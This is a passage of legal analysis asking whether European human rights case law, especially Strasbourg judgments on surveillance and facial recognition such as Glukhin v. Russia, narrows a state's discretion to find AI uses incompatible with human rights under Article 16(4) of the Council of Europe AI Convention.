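A government that ignores Article 16(4) may still have to defend the same use of AI under human rights law. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a separate treaty from 1950, binds every member state of the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) rules on complaints that a state has violated it. The Court does not rule on the AI Convention, but it often decides whether a state's use of a technology respects human rights. That is much the same question as whether the use is "incompatible" with them under Article 16(4).

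On this view, a Party bound by the ECHR cannot freely decide which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, because the Strasbourg Court already decides this. If the Court has held that a use violates the ECHR, the Party can hardly claim in good faith that it considers that use compatible. The Party would still make the finding itself, as the words "it considers" require, but the case law would limit which findings it could defend. Stoyanova connects the AI Convention with human rights law in general terms but does not make this argument about Article 16(4), so it is an inference.

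### How Article 4 brings in human rights law

Article 4 of the AI Convention requires each Party to have measures ensuring that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with its obligations to protect human rights under international and domestic law. The Explanatory Report adds in paragraph 13 that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights obligations. The treaty applies each Party's existing obligations to AI. Under paragraph 41, Parties must review those obligations and make sure that their existing rules are "sufficient and effective" as AI develops.

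This supports the argument because the human rights in Article 16(4) are then the ones that already bind the Party, not a standard its government can make up. Article 1 also supports it by defining the treaty's purpose as ensuring that AI activities are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stoyanova concludes that human rights law is an integral part of interpreting the treaty.

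Paragraph 111 of the Explanatory Report is harder to reconcile with this view, since it leaves each Party to determine what is "incompatible". One answer is that the paragraph gives each Party the decision without settling the standard it must apply. A tax office, for example, decides what a taxpayer owes but has to apply the tax code. Article 21 supports this answer because it rules out interpreting the treaty in a way that limits existing human rights obligations. But the text also allows a Party to reply that it is not limiting those obligations, since it remains fully liable under the ECHR and Article 16(4) leaves only the extra step of considering a ban to its judgment.

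Even if the argument works, "incompatible" would not mean the same thing for every Party, because Article 4 refers to each Party's own obligations. The ECHR binds the signatories that belong to the Council of Europe. It does not bind the EU, but rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that correspond to ECHR rights have the same meaning and scope.

Stoyanova expects the AI Convention and human rights law to shape each other. She cites the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, who thinks the Convention will probably help the Strasbourg Court interpret the ECHR. This reading of Article 16(4) depends on influence in the other direction, and Stoyanova doubts that human rights law has much to offer the Convention yet. The drafters assumed that it was detailed enough to fill out the treaty's general principles, but she thinks it is still developing where AI is concerned. She also finds that Article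 4 adds little detail. Article 6(2) of the Zero Draft would have added more by requiring careful consideration of whether using AI in the public sector was necessary and proportionate, but that requirement was gone by July 2023.

Human rights law can sometimes restore a duty that negotiators took out of a treaty. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, argues that it does so for human oversight, which appears in the Explanatory Report but not in the treaty. The Strasbourg Court has held that states must have effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. Amoroso reasons that human judgment can catch AI errors that technical safeguards alone cannot, so human rights law requires oversight. He does not extend the argument to bans, but it could apply to them. If no safeguard could make a foreseeable risk acceptable, a state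 could meet its obligation only by stopping that use of AI. That would be much harder to prove, because it means ruling out every milder measure.

### What the Strasbourg Court has decided about surveillance

The most relevant judgments concern surveillance and personal data. Article 8 of the ECHR protects private life. A state may interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. The law must also be clear enough to protect people from arbitrary treatment.

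In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), police had taken fingerprints and DNA from an 11-year-old boy, later acquitted of attempted robbery, and from a man whose prosecution for harassment was dropped. The police refused to destroy the data, which English law let them keep indefinitely. The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8 because the power to keep the data was "blanket and indiscriminate", applying whatever the suspect's age, the seriousness of the offence or the outcome of the case. It added that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. The UK kept its DNA database, but Parliament later limited how long police could hold the profiles of people without convictions.

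Two judgments of 25 May 2021 dealt with bulk interception, in which intelligence agencies collect large volumes of communications and then search them. *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about British surveillance. In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, a Swedish legal foundation challenged Sweden's signals intelligence law without having to show that anyone had intercepted its messages. The Court accepted that states may use bulk interception to find unknown threats, but required "end-to-end safeguards", from independent authorisation at the start to independent review afterwards.

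Both states lost because of specific gaps in their safeguards. In the UK, a minister rather than an independent body authorised the warrants, and applications for them did not have to describe the categories of search terms. Sweden did not require its agencies to weigh privacy before sharing material with foreign partners, and had no effective review afterwards. Each state could continue intercepting once it closed the gaps. These judgments apply to Article 16(4) mainly by analogy, because the AI Convention exempts activities that protect national security.

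Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, identify *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) as the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist holding a protest banner. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him at a station a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not giving notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

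Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The Court accepted that they had, since nothing else explained how they identified him so quickly and the government did not deny it. It held that this kind of facial recognition needs a high level of justification, and that live facial recognition, which compares faces with a database as people pass a camera, needs the highest. Glukhin had committed a minor offence, and nobody accused him of violence or of obstructing traffic. The Court unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

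*Glukhin* still appears to be the only Strasbourg judgment on police use of facial recognition. Stoyanova treats the case as close to AI but finds no judgment yet on harm from AI systems as such. The European Court of Human Rights (2025) described the case law on AI as in its initial stages in a background paper for a seminar. Safeguards remain central to newer judgments under Article 8. ACA-Europe (2026), an association of administrative courts, summarises one from 17 February 2026 that is unrelated to AI. In it, the Court objected to broad powers with no time limits, effective oversight or remedy.

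### Do the judgments support bans or only conditions?

The states lost all four cases, but the Court did not require any of them to give up a technology. In *Glukhin*, it declined to consider whether facial recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024) criticises the Court for not examining whether the technology is inherently incompatible with private life, and sees the same caution in *Big Brother Watch*. She suggests that the Court's silence may count against prohibiting live facial recognition on human rights grounds. That goes too far, because the Court expressly left the general question open and a later applicant could raise it.

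The difference between a ban and a condition is also not always sharp. Better legislation could close the gaps in the 2021 cases, but it would not have prevented the violation in the Russian case. Although the Court strongly doubted the quality of Russian law, it found a violation because there was no pressing social need to use facial recognition against a peaceful protester over a minor offence. An authorisation procedure or a limit on storage would not have created such a need. The judgment therefore supports a narrow ban on using facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters for minor offences. *S. and Marper* similarly ruled out keeping every suspect's DNA indefinitely while allowing DNA databases.

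This suits Article 16(4), which also concerns uses rather than whole technologies. The Court called the use of facial recognition against Glukhin "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society". The Zero Draft had used similar words a year earlier, so the match is probably just shared legal vocabulary, but the similarity makes it harder to argue that the Court and Article 16(4) address different concerns.

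*Glukhin* is weaker as a precedent because Russia hardly defended the technology. The government did not answer the Court's specific question about facial recognition, and it stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022. A case against a government with detailed rules and evidence of benefits would be harder to win. The judgment also formally binds only Russia, although other ECHR states should expect the Court to apply the same reasoning to them.

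### An example: live facial recognition at demonstrations

Suppose a Party's police want to use live facial recognition at demonstrations, both to identify people who join unregistered marches and to find anyone in the crowd who is wanted for serious violence.

Under Article 16(4) alone, the interior ministry could decide that both purposes are compatible with human rights. It would then have nothing to assess, and critics could object only that it had decided in bad faith.

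If the Party is bound by the ECHR and Article 4 brings in the case law, the ministry has much less freedom to judge the first purpose compatible. Identifying peaceful marchers because their march is unregistered is close to what the Court condemned in *Glukhin*. The ministry could point out that Glukhin protested alone, while a large unregistered march may block traffic. But it would have no serious argument for identifying marchers who obstruct nobody. It could hardly claim in good faith that it considers this use compatible, so it would have to assess whether to ban it.

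A real case in Austria had some of the same features, although the police used facial recognition after the event, not live. They compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces, and an innocent person came under criminal investigation. epicenter.works, the campaign group that filed the complaint, reports in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* that the data protection authority ruled the police had acted unlawfully.

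The outcome is much less clear when the police search for violent suspects. The Strasbourg Court takes the gravity of the offence into account and accepts that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern identification techniques. The police would still need detailed rules on whom they may look for, who approves each deployment and how long they keep the images. Live cameras also scan everyone at the demonstration, which weakens the police's case, and Cocito faults the Court for not considering this.

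An English case brought by Ed Bridges suggests how a court might decide. He complained that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition near him twice, once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found a violation of Article 8 because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But it considered the use proportionate, and the force later resumed it under revised rules. A ministry could therefore plausibly find the second purpose compatible, and Article 16(4) would not oblige it to consider a ban. An EU country would also have to follow the AI Act's stricter rules on live identification.

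If Japan or Canada ratified the AI Convention, nobody could bring a case against that country at the European Court of Human Rights, and Article 4 would refer instead to the country's other treaties and domestic law. Both countries belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, expression and peaceful assembly. In a 2020 report that the European Court quotes, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights discouraged facial recognition at peaceful assemblies. She also advised against recording participants unless there are concrete signs of serious crime, and recommended that states consider having an independent body, preferably a judicial one, authorise any facial recognition. Neither country has to follow this advice. Canada, unlike Japan, allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but the Committee's findings are not binding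 judgments.

Japan's own law might matter more. In a 1969 case about police photographing a student march in Kyoto, its Supreme Court recognised a freedom not to have one's face photographed without good reason. The court allowed police to take pictures without consent or a warrant if someone was committing a crime or had just done so, the evidence was needed urgently and the method was reasonable, and it found that the photographs in that case met this test. Scanning every marcher in the hope of finding a wanted person would be harder to justify on that reasoning, although the ruling is much older than facial recognition and a modern court might distinguish it.

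### What is left for Article 16(4) to add

Where human rights law already forbids a use, Article 16(4) seems to duplicate it. An ECHR state must not identify peaceful marchers in this way whether or not it assesses the need for a ban, and a marcher it identifies can complain to Strasbourg. Where the case law is unsettled, as with the search for violent suspects, it seems to offer little help in applying the clause, because the ministry cannot rely on it to decide whether a ban is needed.

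This objection is strong where public authorities use AI. Even there, an assessment might lead to a statutory ban that gives every police force a clear rule in advance, which is more useful than a judgment about one protester. The clause could matter more in situations that the Strasbourg Court addresses late or not at all.

Private use is one area where Article 16(4) could add a lot to ECHR protection. People can bring ECHR complaints only against states, so a customer whose face a shopping centre scans would have to show that the state failed to protect them. Under Article 16(4), a Party that had extended the treaty's main chapters to companies, and considered the scanning incompatible with human rights, would have to assess whether to stop it. But Hoxtell expects the exemption of most private activities to limit the treaty's effectiveness, so the clause may have the least effect in this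 area.

Another is harm to democracy. The ECHR requires applicants to be victims of a violation. The Court relaxes this rule for secret surveillance, as the Swedish case shows, but a campaign of AI-generated disinformation could mislead millions of voters without any of them being able to bring a claim. According to Stoyanova, the study that preceded the negotiations treated such wider social effects as a gap, because human rights law focuses on harm to identifiable people. The Council of Europe lists risks to political pluralism, fair elections and judicial independence among those that Parties may wish to address. A Party could find a use incompatible with democracy under Article 16(4) without identifying a victim. But there is much less case law to guide that finding, so the government would have more freedom not to make it.

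The clause could also lead a state to act before harm occurs. Police arrested Glukhin in August 2019, and the Court ruled almost four years later. By September 2020 all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 surveillance cameras had live facial recognition, and by 2022 the city had more than 220,000 cameras. A moratorium could have delayed the system until the city had proper rules. Other provisions already require early action. The first two paragraphs of Article 16 call for risk assessment from the start, and ECHR states must guard against foreseeable harm. Article 16(4) adds a duty to consider stopping the use altogether, but that duty does not apply when a government is unsure whether the use is incompatible, which is when a moratorium would make the most sense.
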